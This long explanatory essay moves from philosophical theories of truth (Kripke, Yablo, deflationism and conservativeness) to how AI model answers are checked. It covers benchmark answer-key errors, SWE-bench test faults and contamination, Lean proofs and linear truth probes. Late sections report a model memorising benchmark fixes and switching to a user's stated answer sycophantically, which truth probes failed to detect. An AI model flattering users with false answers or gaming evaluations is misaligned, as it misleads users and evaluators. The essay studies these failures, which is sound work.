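The learner never gets to call D true, but she can't deny that it is true either, because Kripke's rule allows that only if she may deny D itself, and she has no grounds to. Kripke accepted that speakers can say that D is not true only in a richer language, after reflecting on how the stages work. He admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained, meaning Tarski's series of languages in which each describes truth for the one below.

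Kripke also described a way to let speakers call such sentences not true. After reaching a fixed point, they count "true" as false of everything they haven't called true. Dummett treated claims that are neither true nor false in the same way. Kripke thought his original rule came first, because the second use of "true" only makes sense to someone who has thought about the first. The second use is also verified differently. Someone who says in this sense that D is not true has to study the stages, because she can't get any evidence against D itself.

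Kriener (2014), in *Groundedness*, asks why philosophers should care about this order of stages. We can also build 28 in steps from 2, 4 and 7, by forming 2 + 4 = 6, 2 + 7 = 9 and 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 and adding the results, but those steps have no philosophical importance. Kriener thinks that Kripke's order matters because it follows an order of explanation. Snow's being white explains why it is true that snow is white, and the learner reaches the two in that order. If this is right, D has no verification method and nothing outside D could make it true. The inheritance view doesn't help, since D could inherit its way of being true only from itself.

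### Nixon and Jones

D is a philosopher's example, and one might hope to avoid such trouble by banning sentences about themselves. Kripke used the Watergate scandal to show that this wouldn't work. Suppose Jones says only one thing about it:

Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false.

Normally we would check this by listing what Nixon said and checking each item. Suppose Nixon made eleven assertions about Watergate. Of the first ten, five are true and five are false. The eleventh is:

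Everything Jones says about Watergate is true.

If Jones's claim is true, then so is Nixon's eleventh assertion, which makes six of the eleven true and five false. Most of Nixon's assertions then aren't false, so Jones's claim is false. If Jones's claim is false, then Nixon's eleventh assertion is false too, which makes six of the eleven false and Jones's claim true. Neither man's sentence can consistently be true or false.

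Now suppose a historian finds a document showing that one of Nixon's five true assertions was false. At least six of the eleven are then false, regardless of the eleventh, so Jones's claim is true, and so is Nixon's assertion about it. If the historian had instead found that one of the five false assertions was true, at most five of the eleven would be false, so Jones's claim and Nixon's assertion about it would both be false. The wording is the same in all three cases, so nobody could have found the paradox by inspecting the sentences alone. Kripke concluded that many ordinary statements about truth, and probably most, are "risky", because they would be paradoxical if the facts were unfavourable enough.

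Applied to English, Tarski's approach would rule out the risk of paradox by giving "true" an unspoken number. True₁ would apply to sentences that don't use the word, true₂ to sentences that use only true₁, and so on. Kripke objected that speakers don't know which number they would need. He imagined John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, saying that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, while Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's statement. With numbered truth predicates they can't both succeed, because each would need a higher number than the other.

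Yet we can often work out who is right. If Dean has made at least one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's statement about Nixon is true. Someone checking them has to start with Dean's other statement, then assess Nixon's, and then Dean's statement about Nixon. The facts about who said what determine this order.

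### General claims that include themselves

In a story Kripke retells, Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. Russell thought this was the only false thing Moore had ever said. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was a version of the liar paradox and couldn't simply have been false.

Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, imagines Moore answering "Everything I say is true." Suppose his only other statements were that ice is cold and that Jello isn't hot. His answer attributes truth to those statements and to itself, and because it includes itself, it never gets a truth value in Kripke's stages. It can be called either true or false without contradiction, since if it were false it would be its own counterexample. But most people would say that Moore had spoken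 truly, or at least that his answer was better off than D.

Yablo rejects two easy repairs. One is to take Moore to mean that everything *else* he says is true, but a person who announces that everything he says is true, with the possible exception of this announcement, sounds like a trickster. The other is to take him to mean that everything he says is true insofar as it has a truth value, but then someone who had uttered only liar and truth-teller sentences could truthfully vouch for himself.

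His own proposal is based on how the sentence would be checked. To confirm Moore's answer, we check the statement about ice, the statement about Jello, and the answer itself, which leads us to check ice and Jello again. Yablo calls such a sentence tethered, because every step of the check is connected to ordinary facts. To refute the answer, we would need a false statement by Moore. The only candidate is the answer itself, so the attempt to refute it keeps returning to the answer and never reaches ice or Jello. In "Ice is cold, and D", by contrast, the second half is not connected to any ordinary facts.

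Yablo suggests that a sentence is true, in a sense looser than Kripke's, if there is a consistent and tethered way to support its truth and no such way to support its falsity. He needs the second condition because of an example from Vann McGee, in which each of two sentences says that the other is false and that ice is cold. We could consistently call either one true and the other false, and both choices would be tethered, but we have no reason to prefer either choice.

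Suppose a reference book contains the sentence "Every statement in this book is true." If Yablo is right, a reader who has confirmed all the other statements doesn't have to check this one separately. In Kripke's theory, one false statement is enough to make this sentence false and grounded, even if other statements in the book are ungrounded.

In Kripke's construction, even a generalisation as simple as "Every true sentence is true" has no truth value. One of its instances is "If D is true, then D is true," which lacks a truth value because D does, and so the generalisation lacks one too. Kripke described an alternative, based on an idea of Bas van Fraassen's, in which a sentence counts as true if it would be true however we assigned truth values to the sentences that lack them. "Every true sentence is true" then counts as true, and we can verify it from its logical form without settling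 its instances. But "The liar sentence is true or it isn't" also counts as true, although neither half of it does.

### Everything that arithmetic proves

Some general attributions are hard to establish even when no sentence refers to itself. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms describe adding 1, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property that a formula of arithmetic can express, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

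Suppose Chen asserts the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. None of these contains the word "true", so there are no loops. As with "7 is prime", we can call any one theorem true once we have a proof of it. But "everything Chen says is true" has a consequence that the single attributions lack.

If all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, then Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that 0 = 1, and if "0 = 1" were true, then by the equivalence schema 0 would equal 1, which it doesn't. Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can be written as a statement about numbers. By his second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this statement unless it is inconsistent. So a theory that proves that all of Chen's assertions are true also proves something about numbers that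 Chen never asserts.

### Which principles about truth are strong enough?

The weakest candidates are the instances of the equivalence schema for arithmetic, such as "'7 is prime' is true if and only if 7 is prime". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), adding all of them to Peano arithmetic is conservative, meaning that it yields no new theorems of pure arithmetic.

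The reason is that any one proof uses only finitely many instances. Suppose a proof uses the instances for "7 is prime" and "8 is prime". We can replace "x is true" throughout with "x is '7 is prime' and 7 is prime, or x is '8 is prime' and 8 is prime". The proof still works and no longer contains "true". This also holds if we allow induction on properties that contain "true". So the instances alone can't prove that all of Chen's theorems are true, because that would give us a proof of consistency. They don't even prove that, for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation is true. Halbach (2015), in *Classical compositional truth*, quotes Tarski's complaint that such a theory "would lack the most important and most fruitful general theorems".

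Tarski's own definition suggests stronger axioms, called compositional axioms, which cover all arithmetical sentences at once. A negation is true if and only if the sentence it negates is not true. A conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are. A sentence about every number is true if and only if all its instances are, and there are similar axioms for "or" and "some". A 1981 proof by Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan implies that these axioms are also conservative, provided that induction still applies only to properties that don't involve truth.

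*Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) shows that we can also add the principle that every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is true, without being able to prove any new arithmetic statements. We can then prove that all of Chen's axioms are true and that each step of reasoning he uses leads from truths to truths. We still can't prove that all his theorems are true, because although each proof has finitely many steps, nothing yet lets us draw a conclusion about proofs of every length.

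Induction for "true" fills this gap. It lets us prove that, for every n, every theorem with a proof of at most n lines is true. A one-line proof is an axiom, and the axioms are true. Suppose the claim holds for n. The last line of a proof of n + 1 lines is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. Each earlier line ends a shorter proof, so it is true, and the compositional axioms ensure that the rules preserve truth. The claim therefore holds for n + 1. By induction, all theorems are true, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.

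The proof doesn't need full induction. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) shows that new arithmetical theorems follow even if we allow induction only for properties, including ones about truth, whose definitions quantify only over numbers up to a given bound. Later work found that this weaker theory is equivalent to the compositional axioms plus "all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true".

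An even more innocent-looking principle is enough. *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2021) shows that adding the principle "every true 'or' sentence with any finite number of parts has a true part" to the compositional axioms gives exactly the strength of the weaker induction. Adding the converse, that any such sentence with a true part is true, is conservative.

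The compositional axiom for two-part sentences is enough to prove both halves for any particular ordinary length. For a sentence with five parts, we apply it four times. Proving both halves for every length at once again takes induction. Peano arithmetic can't rule out unintended interpretations that contain infinitely large "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. In some of these interpretations, all the compositional axioms hold, yet an "or" sentence whose length is one of these infinite numbers counts as true even though each of its parts is "0 ≠ 0".

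### Does this refute deflationism?

Shapiro (1998) used results like these against deflationism in *Proof and Truth*, as did Leon Horsten in 1995 and Jeffrey Ketland in 1999. They argued that if "true" only helps speakers generalise and endorse claims without repeating them, adding it to arithmetic shouldn't teach us anything new about numbers, so a deflationist's theory of truth should be conservative. But someone who accepts Peano arithmetic seems committed to the truth of its theorems, and an adequate theory of truth should be able to prove that they are true, which no conservative theory can do. Ketland (2013), in *Reflective Adequacy and Conservativeness*, restates the argument using the theory with both the compositional axioms and full induction.

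Field (1999), in *Deflating the conservativeness argument*, replies that the new theorems come from induction, which is a principle about numbers. We accept induction because every number can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely often, and that is a reason to accept it for any property we can express. Adding the word "true" lets us express more properties, so induction applies to more of them. On this view, the principles that belong to truth itself are conservative, and deflationists never promised that a more expressive language would leave arithmetic unchanged.

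This answers much of the argument, but the new theorems require general principles about truth as well as induction. If we add only the instances of the equivalence schema, full induction for "true" yields no new arithmetic. The result about "or" sentences makes it harder still to separate the two, because "every true 'or' sentence has a true part" looks like a principle about truth and doesn't mention induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kentaro Fujimoto used this result in 2022 to strengthen the argument against deflationism, and Horsten, Luo and Roberts criticised his version in 2024. A defender of Field could reply that the principle covers "or" sentences of *any finite length*, and so depends on facts about numbers.

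Neil Tennant offered deflationists a different reply in 2002. They can express their confidence in Peano arithmetic without the word "true", by accepting every instance of this schema:

If Peano arithmetic proves that p, then p.

One instance of the schema is "If Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." Since 0 isn't 1, it follows that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that 0 = 1, and so it is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove all the instances of the schema, but Tennant thought that a person who accepts Peano arithmetic may reasonably accept them too. Ketland objected that this only assumes what the compositional theory proves. A deflationist can answer that the compositional theory's own assumptions, including induction for "true", are no more certain. But the schema gives only a list of instances, so Tennant's deflationist still needs the word "true", or something equivalent,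 to say in one sentence that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false.

Cieśliński's *The innocence of truth* questions whether deflationism requires conservativeness. Even the instances of the equivalence schema aren't conservative over pure logic. They imply that "0 = 0" is true and its negation isn't, so these are two different sentences, and pure logic can't prove that two things exist. Fujimoto argues in *Deflationism beyond arithmetic* that the debate should concern theories of truth for richer subjects such as set theory, where he thinks deflationists have a better defence.

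The argument seems strongest against deflationists who say that the instances of the schema are the whole theory of truth. They can't prove the generalisations they say we need the word "true" to express. A deflationist who accepts the compositional axioms can prove many of these generalisations, and can add that induction should apply to every property a speaker can express. She then has to give up the idea that her theory of truth makes no difference to arithmetic, but she can still deny that truth has a hidden nature.

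In his review of Lynch for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shapiro points out that a pluralist's full account of mathematical truth should imply the equivalence schema for every mathematical sentence. By Tarski's theorem, no consistent system can define truth for its own language in this way. So the pluralist's account, whether it treats mathematical truth as coherence or something else, has to use resources beyond the mathematics it describes.

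### From each to all

The gap between instances and generalisation also appears without the word "true". Every proof in Peano arithmetic has a code number, and Chen can check by calculation whether any particular number codes a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the answer is always no, and he can prove this within Peano arithmetic for each number. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, he can't prove within Peano arithmetic that no number codes such a proof.

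To get from all the instances to "everything Chen says is true", we need a reason that covers the cases nobody has examined. For the theorems of arithmetic, the reason is that his axioms are true, his rules preserve truth, and every proof reaches its conclusion in finitely many steps. We also need observation to know that Chen asserts only theorems.

The mathematical part of this reasoning is a priori, but it is only as well supported as the principles it uses. Mathematicians have worked with Peano's axioms since 1889 without finding a contradiction, but that evidence comes only from the proofs they have written, while the argument by induction covers every proof. Still, someone who seriously doubted that Peano arithmetic was consistent would have little reason to find the argument reassuring, since it takes place in a theory that contains all of Peano arithmetic and more.

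## How is "the model's answer is true" checked in different subjects?

We can argue that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true because its theorems all come from known axioms by fixed rules. Nobody has a similar argument for the answers of a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, so people check a sample of its answers to find out how often they are true. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way to mark the answers.

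A benchmark score is a count of truth attributions. If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, a person or a program has marked 400 answers right, and each mark amounts to "this answer is true". Someone who sees only the score depends entirely on the marking.

Some outputs, such as code, are neither true nor false. For code, the claim to check is that it does what the user asked.

### Six ways to check an answer

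The easiest check is an answer key. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, a program compares the model's answer with the one on file, so nobody has to read the model's reasoning. For code, programmers write unit tests, which run the code on particular inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real bug reports and requests in public software projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model never sees the tests, and its code counts as correct only if it passes all of them. For formal proofs, mathematicians use checkers such as Lean, the kind of program that Duede and Davey recommended.

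People can also check an answer by looking it up. In 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website about Erdős's problems listed them as open. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, so Weil's claim was false even though it agreed with the website.

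Long answers to medical questions rarely have one correct wording. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had physicians write a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include or avoid. A language model then decides which of these criteria a reply meets. In GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, experts in each field write the tasks. Its grading relies more on judgement, because trained reviewers assess each solution as a whole.

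An expert's opinion may be the only check on a research-level proof. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

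Asking another model is quicker. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the results OpenAI released in October 2026. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This reply is weak evidence against the result unless we know how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct proofs of this kind.

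| Check | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | FrontierMath | The answer matches the one on file | Whether the answer on file is right, and whether the model reasoned well or guessed |
| Proof checker | Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means the same as the informal claim, and whether the result is new |
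| Unit tests | SWE-bench Verified | The code does what the tests require on the inputs they try | What the code does on other inputs, and whether the tests match the request |
| Retrieved sources | GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | A source agrees with the answer | Whether the source is right, complete and up to date |
| Expert rubric | HealthBench | The reply meets the listed criteria | Mistakes that the list doesn't cover |
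| Human or model judge | First Proof, GPT-5.6 Sol | The judge found the answer convincing | What the judge missed, and how often this judge is wrong |

### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key wrongly gives 17 × 23 as 381, a model that correctly answers 391 gets no mark. Anyone who concludes that the model's answer was false inherits the key's mistake.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. Mistakes in such problems are easy to make and hard to notice. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135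 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Some of the errors were in the problem statements. If a problem is worded badly enough, it has no right answer, so correcting the answer key wouldn't help.

Wrong answer keys mostly lower models' scores, because a correct answer never matches a wrong key and an incorrect answer is unlikely to. So if 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 90%. Consistent with this, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the models stayed in broadly the same order. The old scores therefore mostly showed correctly which of two models was better at mathematics, but they often understated how many of the problems a model could solve.

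### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In an audit OpenAI published in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

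The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the user never asked for. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for work the request didn't mention. One request describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the bug described in the request and failed because of the other two.

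The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left room for only 2.7 more percentage points unless models could pass tests that a good programmer would fail.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. For one of them, the code needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of the software. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some tasks, so all of them had probably been trained on part of the benchmark.

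Code that a model remembers works just as well as code it worked out, so this kind of contamination doesn't make the claim "this code fixes the bug" any less true. But it does make the model's score weaker evidence that it will fix a bug it hasn't seen. Chen's record would be misleading in the same way if he had known which of his claims the auditor would check.

The February audit was unlikely to find tests that let bad code through, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An investigation of the flagged tasks by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimates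 that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

This audit did find tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Using the agents' count, the number is at least 56. Some of that code may have been good, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but a pass on a broken task isn't enough to show that.

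### What a proof checker checks

Lean seems to avoid this problem, because no one has to write tests or an answer key. Someone writes a formal statement along with its proof, and a program called the kernel checks the steps. The kernel might have a bug, but that is unlikely because it is small and many people have examined it.

The proof shows that the formal statement is true, but it doesn't show that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture in Lean and carelessly defines "prime" so that every odd number counts as prime. The statement "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" now has a one-line proof:

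n = 1 + (n − 1)

If n is even, both 1 and n − 1 are odd. Lean would accept this proof, which is correct, but the theorem isn't about primes.

Real mismatches can be harder to spot. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that it never goes below zero, which makes 2 − 3 = 0 a theorem. A mathematician who uses this subtraction when she means the ordinary kind has not stated what she intended. A theorem can also begin with conditions that no object meets, which makes it true but uninformative.

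A second program could compare the formal statement with another formal statement, but someone would then have to check that this second statement matched the informal claim. Eventually a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement and its definitions, or trust a model to do so.

On the Lean project's leaderboard for AI systems, software verifies the solutions automatically, but the organisers accept new problems only after a careful review.

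Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. They fill 249 pages, and each has a Lean proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean can confirm that the ten claims are true by comparing them with the Lean theorems and their definitions, without checking the 249 pages of argument.

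In September OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is established, but Lean hasn't verified the argument in the paper. A mathematician who uses a step from that argument still has to check it herself.

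A Lean proof also gives no evidence that a result is new. Scientific American describes a result by OpenAI's model Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI seemed to overlook this in its first press release, and only someone who knows the literature could have noticed it.

### The 722 manuscripts

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Mathematicians couldn't give the same attention to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released at once on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes these manuscripts to an unreleased internal model.

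Only some of these results have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from the end of November, puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures needn't conflict, because OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, and a family can include a main result along with its consequences and alternative proofs. But 42% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen manuscript has passed a Lean check.

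OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The three claims failed together, much as Chen's would if he had copied them all from one bad table. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct their claims.

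Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that Lean hasn't verified.

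Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This might sound like a separate complaint about openness, but it bears on how far we should trust the unverified results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Imagine that it wrote a proof for every one, that 335 of the proofs were correct, and that OpenAI's screening kept all of these and also let through 1% of the 3,665 bad ones. That would leave about

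335 + 37 = 372

published results, of which one in ten would be false, even though the screening had caught 99% of the bad proofs. These figures are invented, and a Lean check would remove most of the false results it was applied to. But they show that the number of failures matters. With 400 problems instead of 4,000, the same screening would have let through at most one bad proof.

Outsiders can't yet check one of OpenAI's later claims. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, exists in the mathematician's sense. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while it is studied by five physicists, who say they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until then, everyone else has to go by OpenAI's record, which includes the Lean-verified theorems and the withdrawn manuscripts.

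### What a pass is worth

How much a pass tells us depends on the check and on how often the model is right in the first place. Suppose 80% of a model's answers in chemistry are true, and the check passes 95% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones. Then the probability that an answer is true, given that it passed, is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95.

In history, only half of its answers are true, and the check is worse. It passes 80% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones. The probability is now

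(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

So "the model's answer passed" justifies 95% confidence in chemistry and 67% in history. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the figure for history to 80%, if the two checks made independent mistakes. Asking the same judge model twice wouldn't do that, because it would probably miss the same errors both times.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 chemistry questions and 1,000 history questions and reports one combined score. The model passes 800 questions in chemistry and 600 in history, so it scores 70%, although only 65% of its answers are true. Of the 1,400 answers that passed, 1,160 are true, or 83%. Relying on that 83% would lead a historian to trust the model's answers too much and a chemist to trust them too little.

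The score also depends on things other than the model. If 1,800 of the 2,000 questions came from chemistry, the same model would score 78%. If someone improved the history check so that it passed only 10% of false answers, the score on the original mix would fall from 70% to 62.5%, even though a history answer that passed would now be 89% likely to be true. In contrast, correcting the checks in FrontierMath raised the scores.

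A single number is useful only if the reader can also see the result for each subject, the number of questions in it, and the error rates of its check. The error rates are the hardest to get, because measuring them requires answers that a better check has already shown to be true or false. OpenAI, for example, had engineers review tasks that the unit tests had marked. A better check takes more work, so people usually apply it to a small sample.

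### Answers about right and wrong

Suppose someone asks a model about a man who promised to drive his neighbour to hospital but went to a football match instead, and the model answers that breaking the promise was wrong. No answer key exists for this question, and philosophers don't agree on a method for writing one.

A benchmark could ask 100 people and mark the model's answer right if most of them agree with it. A pass would then show that the answer matches the majority view among those 100 people, which anyone can verify by counting. To conclude that the model's answer is true, we would also have to assume that the majority is usually right about such cases, and asking another 1,000 people wouldn't test that assumption. Using expert judges doesn't avoid the problem, because we would first have to find out who the experts are.

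Readers can still check quite a lot besides the facts of the case. If the model's answer includes the claim that most Kantians would condemn the man, a reader can check it against what Kantians have written. A logician can examine whether the stated reasons support the verdict.

We can also look for contradictions. Suppose testers put 100 cases to the model twice, changing only people's names, and it gives opposite verdicts in 30 of them. Two opposite verdicts on the same case can't both be true, so at least 30 of the 200 answers aren't true, and the model's accuracy is at most 85%. The testers can work this out without deciding any moral questions. But this method doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. Someone who agrees with Ayer that moral judgements are neither true nor false would say that none of the 200 answers is true, but could still object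 to the inconsistency.

We could measure a moral judge's error rate on cases that almost nobody disputes, such as torturing someone for fun. A judge who gets those wrong is clearly unreliable, but getting them right is poor evidence about disputed cases such as eating meat, just as Chen's record in addition is poor evidence about his medical claims. We could check the medical claims by following up the patients, but we have no comparable check for the disputed moral cases.

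## Could one test detect truth in every subject?

With open-weight models, which anyone can download, researchers can examine the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. If some pattern in those numbers appeared with all true claims and only true claims, whatever the subject, people could check an answer about chemistry without doing any chemistry. They could also test disputed claims about promises or eating meat, which have no answer key.

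### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a set of weights, one for each number on the list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It classifies the statement as true if the total is above zero and false if it is below. Suppose the list had only two numbers and the weights were 3 and −2. A statement with activations 1.0 and 0.5 would get 3 − 1 = 2, so the probe would classify it as true. One with 0.2 and 0.9 would get 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2, so the probe would classify it as false.

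To find good weights, researchers give the model many statements they have already labelled true or false. They record the activations, and a program adjusts the weights until the totals separate the two groups as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a "truth direction". They then test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on.

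They often measure success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher total than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements get 2.0, 0.8 and −0.1, and two false ones get 0.5 and −1.2, the true statement has the higher total in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

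AUROC measures only the order of the totals. A probe might rank every true medical claim above every false one, and so score 1, yet still classify them all as true because every total is above zero. Moving the cut-off would solve this, but choosing where to put it requires some medical claims that have already passed or failed a medical check.

### Early hopes for a single direction

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier got 49% of claims about Spanish–English translations right, no better than guessing. The probes got 97%, so they were using information in the activations that the wording alone doesn't provide.

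In the same comparison, probes trained only on "larger than" statements failed on "smaller than" statements. The probe on the smaller of two models got 7% right, and the probe on the larger model got 55%. A probe that had learned to detect whether the larger number came first would get nearly every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the first probe did, since "ninety is larger than sixty" is true and "ninety is smaller than sixty" is false.

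In 2024 Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some earlier probes similarly failed on statements containing "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether probes can handle negation depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. Probes in the middle layers ranked the negated sentences well.

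Truth directions appeared in later layers for arithmetic and for claims that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes also transferred less well as claims took more steps to work out. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), earlier research found that probes transfer between similar tasks but not between very different ones, and concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

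### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the hopeful results with the failures. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated key experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Their statements came in five types:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
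| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | (of telling a jury the correct information) This is not wrong. |

Each type had about 1,200 statements, half of them true, except that the ethical set had 4,000. Probes trained on one type had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that type, and they also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

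Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated them with an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert, such as a mathematician with a PhD from Berkeley, and said which answer she favoured. The 70B model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. Probes trained on the five types barely distinguished these switched answers from honest ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The result was similar when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the probes were missing real falsehoods and not just changes of mind.

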